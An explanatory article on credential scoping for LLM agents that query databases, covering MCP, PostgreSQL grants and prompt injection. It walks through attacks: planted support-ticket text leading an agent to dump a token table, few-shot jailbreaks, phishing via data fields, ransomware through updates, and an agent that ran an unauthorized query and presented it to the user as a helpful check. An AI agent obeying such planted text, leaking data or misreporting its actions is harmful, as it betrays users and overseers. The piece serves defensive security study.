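# Least-privilege credentials for LLM agents and the danger of long-lived database access

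## Agents, tools and database access

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), a system trained to continue text, to carry out tasks by operating other software. Companies use agents to answer customers' questions about orders, prepare reports and change records, which usually requires access to a database. A database requires a credential before it accepts a query. The credential is a password, key or token that the database accepts as proof of who is calling. Operators often give an agent one credential when it starts. That credential may stay valid for months, and it may let the agent read or delete every table even when its task concerns a single order.

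An agent with broad database access can delete a whole table by mistake. An outsider who plants text where the model will read it may also be able to steer the agent into copying or destroying data. The usual answer is least privilege, which means the operator gives the agent only the permissions its task needs. Computer scientists had formulated this principle by 1975. It is harder to apply to agents because nobody knows in advance exactly which queries a model will write.

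### How an agent calls a tool

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by its loop, in which a model repeatedly calls tools to complete a task that a person has stated in ordinary language. A tool is a function that the model can request, such as a database query or a message to another company's service. The model cannot run a tool itself because it only takes in and produces text. The agent process, an ordinary running program, sends text to the model, receives its requests and carries them out.

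Suppose a support worker asks whether order 4417 has shipped. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling* describe essentially the same cycle for the two companies' models:

1. The agent process sends the model the question and a list of available tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes.
2. The model returns a tool call, a short structured record that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the argument might be `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 4417`, a query in SQL, the standard database language.
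3. The agent process extracts the argument and runs the query over its own connection to the database.
4. The agent process sends the model a new request containing the conversation so far, the tool call and the rows from the database, now as text.
5. The model writes an answer or emits another tool call, in which case the process goes back to step 3.

The agent process holds the credential and uses it only at step 3. The model needs the schema and the result, but not the tool's code or the password that the code uses. Even without seeing the password, the model can use the access that the password grants, because the model picks the tool and writes the arguments. How much this matters depends on the tool's design. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model supply values that their code already has. For example, a refund tool can take no arguments and let the program fill in the order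 number. A tool that accepts any SQL statement, by contrast, leaves almost every choice to the model.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Agentic AI Foundation). A host application runs one or more clients, and each client communicates with exactly one server, a separate program that offers tools (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). The client launches a local server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output streams (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). A remote server runs on the service's own infrastructure, and the client reaches it over HTTP (Google Cloud, *MCP server overview*). The July 2026 version removed the opening handshake between client and server. Each request is now independent and carries its own protocol version and client identity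 (Model Context Protocol, release notes, 2026).

MCP changes which program holds the database credential. A local MCP server holds it on the same machine as the agent, often under the same user account. A remote server can keep the database password on its own side, so the agent needs only a token for the server. In either case, the server uses the database credential when the model makes a tool call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that four parties may be involved in one call: the user who requested the task, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request.

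### How a database identifies its caller

This section uses PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, as its example, though other products differ in detail. To open a connection, a program names a database role, which is the account under which the database runs queries, and proves its right to that role, typically with a password. PostgreSQL checks the proof when the connection opens, then runs every statement on the connection with the role's permissions, whether the connection lasts a second or a week. Applications commonly keep a pool of open connections and reuse them for many users, so thousands of people may share one database role.

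Permissions attach to the role through grants. A new role has no access to another role's tables until the owner or an administrator grants it, and each grant covers particular actions: reading rows (SELECT), adding them (INSERT), changing them (UPDATE) or removing them (DELETE). A grant can also stop at certain columns. Row-level security goes further and limits a role to some of a table's rows. An administrator could set up a support agent like this:

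```
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (status) ON orders TO support_agent;
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY eu_only ON orders TO support_agent
  USING (region = 'EU');
```

The first line lets the role read orders and change their status column, and nothing else. The rest restricts the role to European orders. PostgreSQL applies the policy's condition to each row, so a query for all orders succeeds and returns only the European ones. If an administrator enables row-level security on a table and writes no policy, ordinary roles see no rows. Row-level security does not apply to TRUNCATE, which empties a whole table, so only the grant for that command controls it.

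Some roles are exempt from these policies. Superusers bypass both grants and row-level security. Roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute bypass row-level security, as does the table's owner unless an administrator has forced the policies on the owner too. An agent that connects as the owner, perhaps because the developers used that role to create the tables, therefore bypasses every row policy on them by default, and PostgreSQL gives no warning.

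In this scheme, the database can check whether a role may access a given table and row, but it cannot determine why a query was sent. It has no information about who gave the agent its task or what text the model had read before it wrote the query, unless the application passes that information along.

### Authentication, authorization and two design principles

A database checks who the caller is when it opens a connection (authentication) and separately checks whether that caller may run a given query (authorization). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes the two in its glossary and defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, which makes it the unit of accountability. In the database above, the principal is the role.

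Their opening section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, illustrates differing authority with an airline. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list for certain flights. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it, for example, goes to the right manager. Both clerks are who they say they are, so checking their identities more carefully would not settle who should have the list. Surapani and colleagues apply the same distinction to agents, which may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

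Saltzer and Schroeder went on to list eight design principles, two of which matter most for agents. One is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that this limits the damage a program can do by accident or error. They added that it shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

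Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." It requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. The rule also made Saltzer and Schroeder suspicious of the common practice of checking authority once and storing the result to save time. If someone's authority changes, the stored result is wrong until the system updates it. A long-open database connection carries part of this risk. PostgreSQL still checks the role's grants as it runs each query, but it keeps using the identity established at the start of the connection and does not recheck whether the caller should still be using that role.

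Least privilege requires someone to know what the task is. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps, which mostly do a fixed set of things, so developers can list the permissions an app needs before anyone installs it. An agent's task is defined only by the user's instruction. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the next instruction is to summarize the issue, the agent needs different permissions. An operator who chooses a credential before the first instruction arrives has to guess what the agent will need, and it is easiest to grant broad access.

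Surapani and colleagues treat the tool call as the natural place for the check, because the requester, action, target and arguments are all known at that point. Christodorescu and colleagues are more cautious about enforcing rules at this layer alone. Many agents lack a clean layer between deciding and acting, and a rule about clicks and keystrokes is too low-level to express what the user wanted. Enforcement at this layer is easier for databases than for browsers, because an SQL statement names the tables and the kind of action.

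### The confused deputy

A program can pass every identity check and still use its authority for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this failure and illustrated it with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in its home directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the file in SYSX that held the company's billing records. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

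The compiler's code was correct until someone added the licence. Hardy explains that adding a check to the compiler would not have been a good repair, because a ban on output to other directories would have blocked legitimate uses, and a ban on the billing file alone would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The underlying problem was that the compiler drew authority from both the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name an object and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

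An agent with a database credential is in much the same position as the compiler. The operator grants the role its permissions, but the requests come from users who may have no right to most of what the role can reach. When the agent runs a query, PostgreSQL checks the role's permissions and allows the query, as the operating system at Tymshare did with the compiler's request.

### Prompt injection

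Unlike the Tymshare user, who had to run the compiler, an attacker can influence an agent without using it. In prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, an attacker places text in material the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) gives a database example, in which a merchant writes an instruction to drop the users table into a product description for matcha tea. An agent that reads the description to summarize the shop's products may then delete the table.

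The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack on websites. If a site builds its database query by pasting a visitor's input into the SQL text, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL that changes what the query does. Parameterized queries reliably prevent this. The program sends the statement with placeholders and supplies the visitor's input separately. The database parses the statement and fixes its structure before using the input, so the input can only be a value.

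A language model has no such parser. It receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the text of a product description as one sequence, and predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can mark the untrusted parts, train the model to give instructions priority over anything in the data, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterized queries eliminate SQL injection. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a defence stopping 99% of attempts still lets attackers exploit the remaining 1%. They also note that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. A tool's documentation consists of such instructions, and an agent summarizing one issue may rightly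 read another that the first refers to. A blanket rule against obeying outside text would therefore make an agent less useful.

Parameterized queries also don't protect a database tool that accepts free-form SQL, because the model writes the whole statement. If text in a product description leads the model to write a DROP TABLE command, that command is valid SQL, and the database will run it if the role has permission to drop the table.

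David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy." Hardy could repair the compiler by changing how it received its authority, but there is no comparable repair for the model itself. The advice to designers is to assume that an attacker who controls some of the text the model reads may be able to do whatever the agent's tools allow, and to limit those tools outside the model. If the tool is a database connection, the outer limit is whatever the database role permits.

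## How an agent process comes to hold full-power credentials

An agent usually receives its credentials before its first task. A developer writes them into a settings file when installing a tool, and the agent process and its MCP servers load them at startup. Every task then runs with the same access.

### From the configuration file to the database connection

A developer who wants an agent to query PostgreSQL can install an existing MCP server instead of writing a tool. One such server is Crystal DBA's *Postgres MCP Pro*. To install it, the developer edits the settings file of an MCP client such as Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application. For a company's support database, the entry might look like this:

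```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "support-db": {
      "command": "postgres-mcp",
      "args": ["--access-mode=unrestricted"],
      "env": {
        "DATABASE_URI":
          "postgresql://support_app:pw123@db.internal:5432/support"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The long value at the end is a connection string, which combines a role name (`support_app`), the role's password, the database machine's address and the database name. A program that has the string and can reach the machine needs nothing else to log in.

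When Claude Desktop starts, it reads this file and launches `postgres-mcp` as a child process. Every process has an environment, a set of named text values that its parent process can fill in at launch. According to the Model Context Protocol's debugging guide, a local server inherits only a few of these values automatically, so the developer lists any others under `env`. Claude Desktop copies `DATABASE_URI` into the server's environment, and the server uses it to connect as `support_app`. Every query on that connection then runs with that role's permissions. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that systems behind an MCP server authorize requests by the server's identity alone.

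The debugging guide also tells developers to restart the client after changing the configuration. To give the agent a narrower role for one task, a developer would therefore have to edit the file and restart the client. Hardly anyone will do that between two support tickets, so in practice the developer picks a single role that covers every task the agent might receive.

The `--access-mode` setting offers some protection. Playbooks' *PostgreSQL MCP server*, a catalogue page for the same software, recommends unrestricted mode (full read and write access) for development and restricted mode (read-only) for production. However, the mode only controls what this server will run. Another program that obtained the connection string could still use all of the database role's permissions.

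Other clients handle the secret in much the same way. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a developer can pass it on the command line with an `--env` option. Claude Code then saves the server's configuration for one developer in one project, for one developer in all projects, or in a file called `.mcp.json` that the whole team shares. If a developer types a password into the shared file, everyone who copies the project receives it. On Glama, the *VS Code* page for DBHub, another database server, first shows the connection string as a launch argument in a project file, then shows a version in which the editor prompts for it. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* advises developers to use references instead of literal credentials. Either method keeps the password out of the file, but the server still receives it at launch and connects with the same role.

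Without MCP the route is shorter, because the agent process reads the connection string from its own environment and opens the database connection itself.

### The MCP rule for local servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an authorization flow based on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user log in to a service and grant a program a limited token without giving the program the user's password. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes this flow optional and defines it only for HTTP connections. Local servers, which exchange messages with the client through standard input and output, "SHOULD NOT follow this specification, and instead retrieve credentials from the environment." In standards documents, SHOULD NOT is a strong recommendation that allows exceptions, so a local server may still run its own login.

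The rule makes sense for the link between client and server. The client launches the server itself on the same machine, so they have little reason to authenticate to each other. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* compares this to piping data to curl, a command-line program for web requests, where running the program implicitly authenticates the user. But the rule doesn't cover how the server should log in to the database, and Stack Overflow notes that the exact mechanism is outside the MCP specification. A developer could comply by supplying a role that reads two tables or one that owns all of them.

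Remote servers can use the OAuth flow, whose tokens can limit what the holder may do, but logging in does not by itself narrow access. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, runs a remote MCP server that has users log in instead of pasting a key into a file. The agent can reach every project in the organization unless the user names one in the server's address, and read-only access is off by default. Supabase recommends both restrictions, and its dashboard includes them in the address that users copy, but the basic configuration in its README has neither.

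### Authority and excess

The authority of an agent process is the union of everything its credentials allow. Let the process hold credentials c₁ to cₙ, and let P(c) be the set of actions that credential c permits, such as reading the orders table. Let N(t) be the set of actions that task t needs. The authority A and the excess E(t) are then:

```
A    = P(c₁) ∪ P(c₂) ∪ … ∪ P(cₙ)
E(t) = A − N(t)
```

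A depends only on the credentials, so it stays the same from task to task, while N(t) changes with each instruction. Under perfect least privilege, E(t) would be empty for every task.

Each tool uses a particular credential, but the model chooses among all the tools. Because it reads instructions and data together, a sentence in a customer's ticket can influence a call to any of them. The agent process runs the call with whichever credential that tool needs. The process can't reliably tell which text led to the call, so it can't reserve one credential for requests from staff and another for requests that began with a customer. A planted instruction or an ordinary misunderstanding can therefore reach everything the credentials together permit.

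Each tool's design limits how much of A the model can use through it, but a free-form SQL tool exposes the whole database role. A tool that runs shell commands may expose much more, because it can often read the settings file and recover the other tools' credentials. The threat taxonomy *MCP-38* (2026) includes a similar scenario, in which a tool named `printEnv` returns every environment variable, including the database's address string and a cloud access key. Carefully limiting the other tools offers little protection if the agent also has a tool like this.

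Developers often expose more tools than they intended. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes that GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files, and that most host applications give users no easy way to select a safe subset. Almost all hosts also accept new tools that a server adds while it is running, so the model may gain access to more of what a credential permits during a session even though nobody has changed the credential. Supabase's default tools include one for running raw SQL and one for deploying code, so someone who installs the server to query a table also lets the agent publish software.

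### A worked example

A hypothetical company has a support database with 40 tables, and a developer gives the agent the role that the company's main application already uses. This role has all four data privileges (SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE) on every table, or 40 × 4 = 160 table-privilege pairs.

A customer writes to ask why a parcel is late. To answer, the agent reads the `tickets` and `orders` tables and adds its reply to `messages`. It needs only SELECT on `tickets`, SELECT on `orders` and INSERT on `messages`, which are three of the role's 160 pairs of data privilege and table. The other 157, or 98%, are excess, including DELETE on `orders` and SELECT on the table of staff salaries.

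The count is crude because it gives every pair the same weight, although deleting payment records is far more serious than reading a list of countries. It also understates the excess access within the three pairs the task needs. The ticket concerns one order, but SELECT on `orders` covers every customer's orders, so if the table holds 200,000, the agent can read 199,999 unrelated ones. The count also omits privileges outside the four. If the application's role created the tables, it owns them and can drop them.

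The company later gives the same agent an email account, so that it can send replies directly, and a deployment key, so that engineers can ask it to release new versions of the website. The process now holds three credentials:

| Credential | What it allows | What the ticket needs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database role | 160 table-privilege pairs | 3 pairs | 157 pairs |
| Email account | Any message to any address | One reply to the customer | Every other message and recipient |
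| Deployment key | Publishing any code to the live website | Nothing | All of it |

Counting permissions one by one doesn't show the risk of combining them. Before the company added the email account, someone who steered the agent could make it read customer records but still needed a way to get them out. Now the union of permissions also lets the agent send those records to an outside address, which makes every SELECT privilege more useful to an attacker. Real setups also combine database and email access. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code suggests asking the agent to find the email addresses of ten users in a PostgreSQL database, and also suggests having it draft Gmail invitations to those users.

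The deployment key indirectly gives the agent the website's database access, because code the agent publishes runs on the company's servers with the website's database role. Restricting the agent's own role to the three pairs it needs would therefore not be enough to protect the database, since the agent could publish code that queries the other tables. To find A for this process, the operator has to include both what each credential permits and what it can be used to obtain.

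### Why developers accept broad credentials

A single connection string is the easiest credential to set up, and early examples used one. Tal Skverer of the security company Astrix, whose survey appears below, recalls that almost all the first sample MCP servers relied on broad credentials that never expired. The PostgreSQL sample took a plain username and password. MCP's developers later corrected the official examples, but thousands of people had already built servers the same way.

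For some services, a developer has no better option than a long-lived API key. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) says that many tools ask users for such keys because the service behind the tool does not support OAuth. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes an automation engine that accepts only a static API key. It adds that the same server may have to handle both a person, whose calls should run under that person's account, and an unattended job, which needs a service account, so no single type of credential suits both.

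Excess permissions are also common in software that doesn't use AI. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examines serverless applications, in which a cloud provider runs small functions on request. In one task-management application, five functions share a policy that grants six permissions on a database table. Each function needs only one of these permissions, but the function that lists tasks can also delete them. Giving each function only the permission it needs removes the other five without breaking anything.

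The researchers could calculate that reduction because the code was fixed and they could read which operation each function performs, but an agent's queries do not exist until the model writes them. Christodorescu and colleagues consider working out new permissions each time the user gives a new instruction. Doing this securely means first clearing the agent's context, so that untrusted text from the previous task cannot influence the new permissions, but then the agent forgets what it has learned. They describe a trade-off between giving an agent more access to improve its performance and restricting it to what the task requires.

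Narrow roles also cause failures that users notice immediately. Suppose the invented company had started with a role that had only the three pairs needed to answer delivery questions. The next customer asks for a refund, so the agent needs to read `payments` and insert a row into `refunds`. PostgreSQL rejects both with a permission error, and the developer has to grant more access or tell the customer to wait. After a few such tickets, granting everything looks like the sensible fix, since the 157 excess pairs cause no errors until something goes wrong.

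Full access is reasonable when an agent works on a developer's laptop with invented test data, because the risk is small. Crystal DBA's unrestricted mode is meant for roughly this case. The same configuration becomes dangerous when someone points it at the live database.

### How common static credentials are

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) surveyed open-source MCP servers on GitHub for Astrix, which sells access controls for AI agents. The team collected 5,205 repositories through GitHub's search, sorted by stars, and had a language model classify the credentials mentioned in each README. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real servers, which left roughly 3,700.

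Skverer reports that 88% of servers require credentials. About 53% of all servers use static API keys or personal access tokens, which users create so that programs can access their accounts. Only 8.5% use OAuth, and the language model could not identify the credential type for another 26.4%. Among servers whose credential type it did identify, about 86% use static ones. The survey also found that 79% of API keys reach the server through environment variables, as the support database's connection string does above.

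The survey is good evidence of what server authors tell users to do, but weaker evidence of what companies run, because it covers READMEs and not code or live installations. Skverer also doubts the 88% figure, since a README may mention credentials that its server doesn't need. The language model could not reliably separate sensitive tools from harmless ones, so the survey doesn't measure how much access the credentials give. The type of credential doesn't show this either, because a static key can have narrow permissions and an OAuth token can have broad ones.

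Astrix also had a product to promote. In the same post, it announced a free tool that fetches a secret from a vault when the server starts and puts it in the server's environment variables. Skverer acknowledges that the tool does not fix secrets that are too broad or last too long, and offers Astrix's commercial product for those problems.

Trend Micro, a second security company that sells products in this area, found a similar pattern with a different method. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser collected the source code of 19,402 MCP servers and found that 9,294 of them, or 48%, recommend a `.env` file, a plain text file from which a program loads its environment variables. They warn that MCP configuration files now gather in one place the secrets for every data source an agent uses. The union therefore often exists as a single file on disk.

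Academic researchers have mostly measured how clients authenticate to remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,973 live servers found through two search engines for internet-connected devices. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29.00% used a static token or API key. The OAuth share is more than three times Astrix's, but this does not show that practice improved, because Astrix mostly counted the credentials that servers need for the services behind them, while Zhou and colleagues counted those that clients need for the servers. A server that uses OAuth for its clients may still hold an all-powerful database password.

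The danger of an unauthenticated server depends on what it gives access to. Most of those that Zhou and colleagues examined by hand were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer-records server that lacked authentication by mistake, and anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a much lower rate of OAuth in a smaller group of internet-facing servers, where 380 of 414 lacked it. Many of the static tokens it documents were predictable or empty, so they gave no more protection than having no token.

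Huang and colleagues tested whether servers tie authorization to the caller. They traced the code of 6,137 servers from each tool call to the operation it performs, and ran some of the calls to check the result. Of these servers, 2,846 (46.4%) either lacked authorization or stored it once and reused it for later calls. Another program that can reach such a server may use its credentials without seeing them, so the agent may not be the only route to the permissions the developer granted.

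## How prompt injection uses the agent's own access

The agent process has already logged in to the database, so an attacker who can put text where the model will read it does not need the password. In mid-2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, demonstrated this kind of attack on Supabase with a support ticket.

### The Supabase demonstration

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the company's description of the scenario. A business keeps its customer support threads in a Supabase database. One of its developers uses Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and has connected it to the database through Supabase's MCP server. The same database has a table called `integration_tokens`, which holds secret tokens. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a post by a company that sells access controls for MCP servers, lists the three roles involved:

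| Role | Who uses it | Support tickets | `integration_tokens` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `anon` | Customers, through a public form | Create their own tickets and messages | No access |
| `support` | Support staff | Read and reply | No access |
| `service_role` | The developer's coding agent | Full access | Full access |

The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker files a ticket as an ordinary customer. The message addresses the coding agent instead of the support staff. It asks the agent to read the token table and post the contents as a new message in the ticket. The database stores this as plain text, like any other complaint.
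2. The developer asks the agent to show the latest open ticket. The agent loads the database's schema and fetches the ticket's messages.
3. The messages reach the model in the same stream of text as the developer's request, and the model follows the attacker's message as an instruction.
4. The model writes two more queries. One selects every row of `integration_tokens`, and the other inserts those rows into the ticket thread. The MCP server runs both as `service_role`.
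5. The attacker reloads the ticket page and reads the tokens.

The attacker connected to the database only as a customer and never learned a password. PostgreSQL checked both of the agent's queries and allowed them, because `service_role` may read and write every table. Tricking a support employee would not have worked, because the `support` role has no rights to the token table. Only the agent both read customers' messages and had access to the tokens.

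Two security vendors describe the logs of such an attack differently. Pomerium calls an entry that shows the coding agent reading `integration_tokens` obviously suspicious. Park, in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, a 2026 article for Trend Micro, describes an audit log of routine operations in which conventional monitoring finds nothing to flag. Both can be right, because the database can record the query but would not mark it as a violation when the role had permission. An alert would work only if someone had decided beforehand that this agent should never read the token table, and that person could have revoked the permission instead.

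### Row-level security in the demonstration

General Analysis wrote that the agent's role "bypasses all row-level security (RLS) protections." Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) disputes this, maintaining that MCP does not bypass row-level security and that these rules "remain fully enforced." It adds that an MCP server may operate at a higher privilege, as it did in this case.

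The two statements describe the same mechanism. PostgreSQL applied the row policies to the attacker, who could not have read the token table directly, but Supabase exempts `service_role` from those policies by design. Supabase is therefore right that the MCP server did not defeat the policies, and General Analysis is right that they did not protect the token table. The second fact matters more to someone deciding whether an agent is safe to connect.

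According to Pomerium, Supabase's documentation warns that service keys should never be used in a browser or exposed to customers. The developer in the demonstration literally followed this warning, and no customer saw the key, but text written by a customer determined what the agent did with it.

### Supabase's reply

Supabase accepted that the risk was real but disputed some of the framing. It said the problem came from how language models interact with tools and would affect anyone who connected an agent to a live production database without further safeguards. It also wrote that there had been no reported incident of a Supabase customer losing data through MCP. This is somewhat reassuring, but an attack of this kind triggers no permission error and may look like ordinary use, so a company could suffer one without noticing.

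The reply describes the defences that Supabase had already tried. Its engineers wrapped query results in warnings that told the model not to follow commands inside them, and tested the warnings on less capable models, which are easier to fool. They also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it." David C also doubts that marking untrusted text can eliminate prompt injection.

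Supabase offers read-only and project-scoped modes, but it considers prompt injection the main concern even when the agent cannot write to the database. It mainly recommends keeping agents away from production data and connecting them to development databases or anonymized copies instead. For teams that run the whole system themselves, it also suggests a design that keeps untrusted data away from the model that chooses the tools. The advice about production data is sound, but many users won't follow it because, as Supabase notes in its post, people who build software mostly by prompting an AI often have no separate test environment and develop directly on the production database.

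Most MCP clients, including Cursor and Claude Code, ask the user to approve each tool call, and Supabase recommends leaving this on. In the demonstration, this would have given the developer a chance to notice a query on `integration_tokens` after asking only about a ticket. But Supabase warns that users tire of approving calls and that an attacker may hide the suspicious part of a query off-screen. Its server can now also request confirmation before it runs destructive SQL. Supabase tells users to treat these requests "as a guardrail, not a guarantee", since some clients can answer them automatically. The requests may also never appear when an attacker only copies data.

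### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, shortly before the Supabase case, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) described three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out, but the theft fails if any one of them is missing.

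People can assemble the trifecta by accident, as the hypothetical support company did when it gave its agent an email account as well as database access. In the Supabase case, a single database connection supplied all three parts. The private data was in `integration_tokens`, and the untrusted content was in the support messages, which anyone could write through the public form. The same table of messages also gave the attacker a way to get the data out, because the customer could see new entries in the thread.

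In many business databases, customers write order notes, reviews and profile names into some tables, and an application displays parts of those tables back to them. Other tables hold salaries, payment records or keys. A role that can read and write all of these tables therefore gives an agent the trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, even if the agent has only one tool and no internet access. An operator who looks for risky combinations by counting tools would miss it.

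GitHub's MCP server had the same problem. It could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products, including ChatGPT, Slack and several from Microsoft, in which researchers found such attacks. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data left. But when a user combines tools from different sources, no vendor can block every route. A tool that requests a web page, loads an image or shows the user a link to click can leak stolen data by putting it in the address.

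A read-only connection is only a partial defense. Willison notes that Supabase's read-only mode keeps the attacker from getting data out in the General Analysis attack, because the agent can no longer write to the ticket. If the agent also has a web browser or an email account, the attacker can use that to get the data out instead.

The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, so it understates the risk of damage. An attacker can corrupt or delete data without any way to send it out, as long as the agent reads untrusted text and its role has write access.

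### Experiments on database agents

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, a 2023 paper by Pedro, Castro, Carreira and Santos, examined this weakness before MCP existed. The researchers studied web chatbots that used LangChain, a programming framework, to turn visitors' questions into SQL. They showed that a visitor could get the model to write harmful queries, and that an attacker could plant text in the database for the model to read later. They tested seven models and proposed four defences, including tighter permissions for the database role.

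Trend Micro repeated the exercise in 2025 on a more elaborate agent. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes Pandora, a test agent the company built and connected to Chinook, a sample database that the tests set up with per-user records and restricted tables. When Pandora gets a question, a model classifies it, a model writes the SQL, the database runs the SQL, and a model summarizes the rows. The experiments attacked the three model steps in different ways.

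In the first experiment, the attacker was a logged-in user who wanted the employee records. A direct request failed because Pandora's instructions prohibited it. The user then gave the model several made-up examples in which the user's questions led to the restricted tables, and repeatedly claimed a right to the data. The model wrote the query, and the database returned the records. The attack worked because the database role could read the employee table and only the model's instructions prohibited access.

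In the second experiment, a customer service worker asked for a customer's purchase record, and the model wrote a correct query. The customer had planted instructions in one of the returned fields, such as a delivery note. When the model summarized the results, it followed these instructions and emailed staff a fake security notice from the IT department with a link to a malicious site. Checking the SQL would not have caught the attack, because the query did what the worker had asked. The attack worked because the same process could also send email.

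The third experiment targeted a vector store, which retrieves stored text by similarity of meaning. The attacker submitted an entry with a plausible title, and the system cached it. When other users later searched for something similar, the system retrieved the attacker's entry and passed it to the model. One planted text could affect many people over a long period. Trend Micro designed the systems it attacked in all three experiments, so the results show that the attacks are possible but do not measure how often they work against commercial products.

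The 2026 article moved closer to software that companies run. Park calls the pattern "return-to-tool" because the model finishes reading the planted text and then calls its own approved tools for the attacker. One scenario resembles the General Analysis attack and ends with authentication tokens in a comment thread that customers can read. In another, text in a support ticket leads the agent to encrypt every customer's email address, using PostgreSQL's own encryption functions and a key that only the attacker holds. This form of ransomware needs only untrusted text and permission to update the table. It involves no malicious program, so scanners that look for new files or processes would find nothing.

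Another scenario used a PostgreSQL MCP server advertised as read-only. People had downloaded its image from Docker Hub more than 100,000 times. A flaw that had been public for over a year let certain SQL bypass the restriction. Park argues that agents make this old bug more important, because nobody would trigger it by accident but an agent may run the necessary SQL if a ticket describes it. Trend Micro reported the flaw to Docker in January 2026, and the image disappeared from Docker Hub shortly afterwards.

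A third test used an agent that extracts data from passport photographs for identity checks. Hidden text in a single image led it to disclose other customers' records. Trend Micro tried the attack on 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and it succeeded fully or partly against nearly every vendor's models.

Trend Micro sells security products, and some of the article's claims go too far. Park writes that role-based permissions control which tables an agent can access but not which rows. That is true of ordinary grants, but Park overlooks row-level security. The article's warning that the reader's agent "is already compromised" is a sales line. The experiments do support the narrower claim that containers, firewalls and a safely stored password do little against an attack that runs entirely through the agent's approved tools.

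A stronger model does not remove the problem either. Reco, another security vendor, planted a false routing note in a customer record that an agent would read. The agent ran on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models in 2026, and had instructions to treat record fields as passive data and never follow commands in them. It still queried the sales pipeline for a different company, as the note directed, and described the query to the user as a helpful check for existing deals. This is one example, with no success rate, but it shows that a user could easily mistake an unauthorized query for careful work.

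### Measured success rates

Security researchers call the attack in these examples indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's text reaches the model through a document, web page or tool result. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. Several groups now measure how often indirect injection works, but they report different kinds of rates. A per-attempt rate is the share of all attacks that succeed. A per-scenario rate is the share of test situations in which at least one attempt succeeds, so it rises with the number of attempts the tester allows.

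The largest public test is a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Some attack templates worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several families of models, so attackers can sometimes reuse an attack on a new target.

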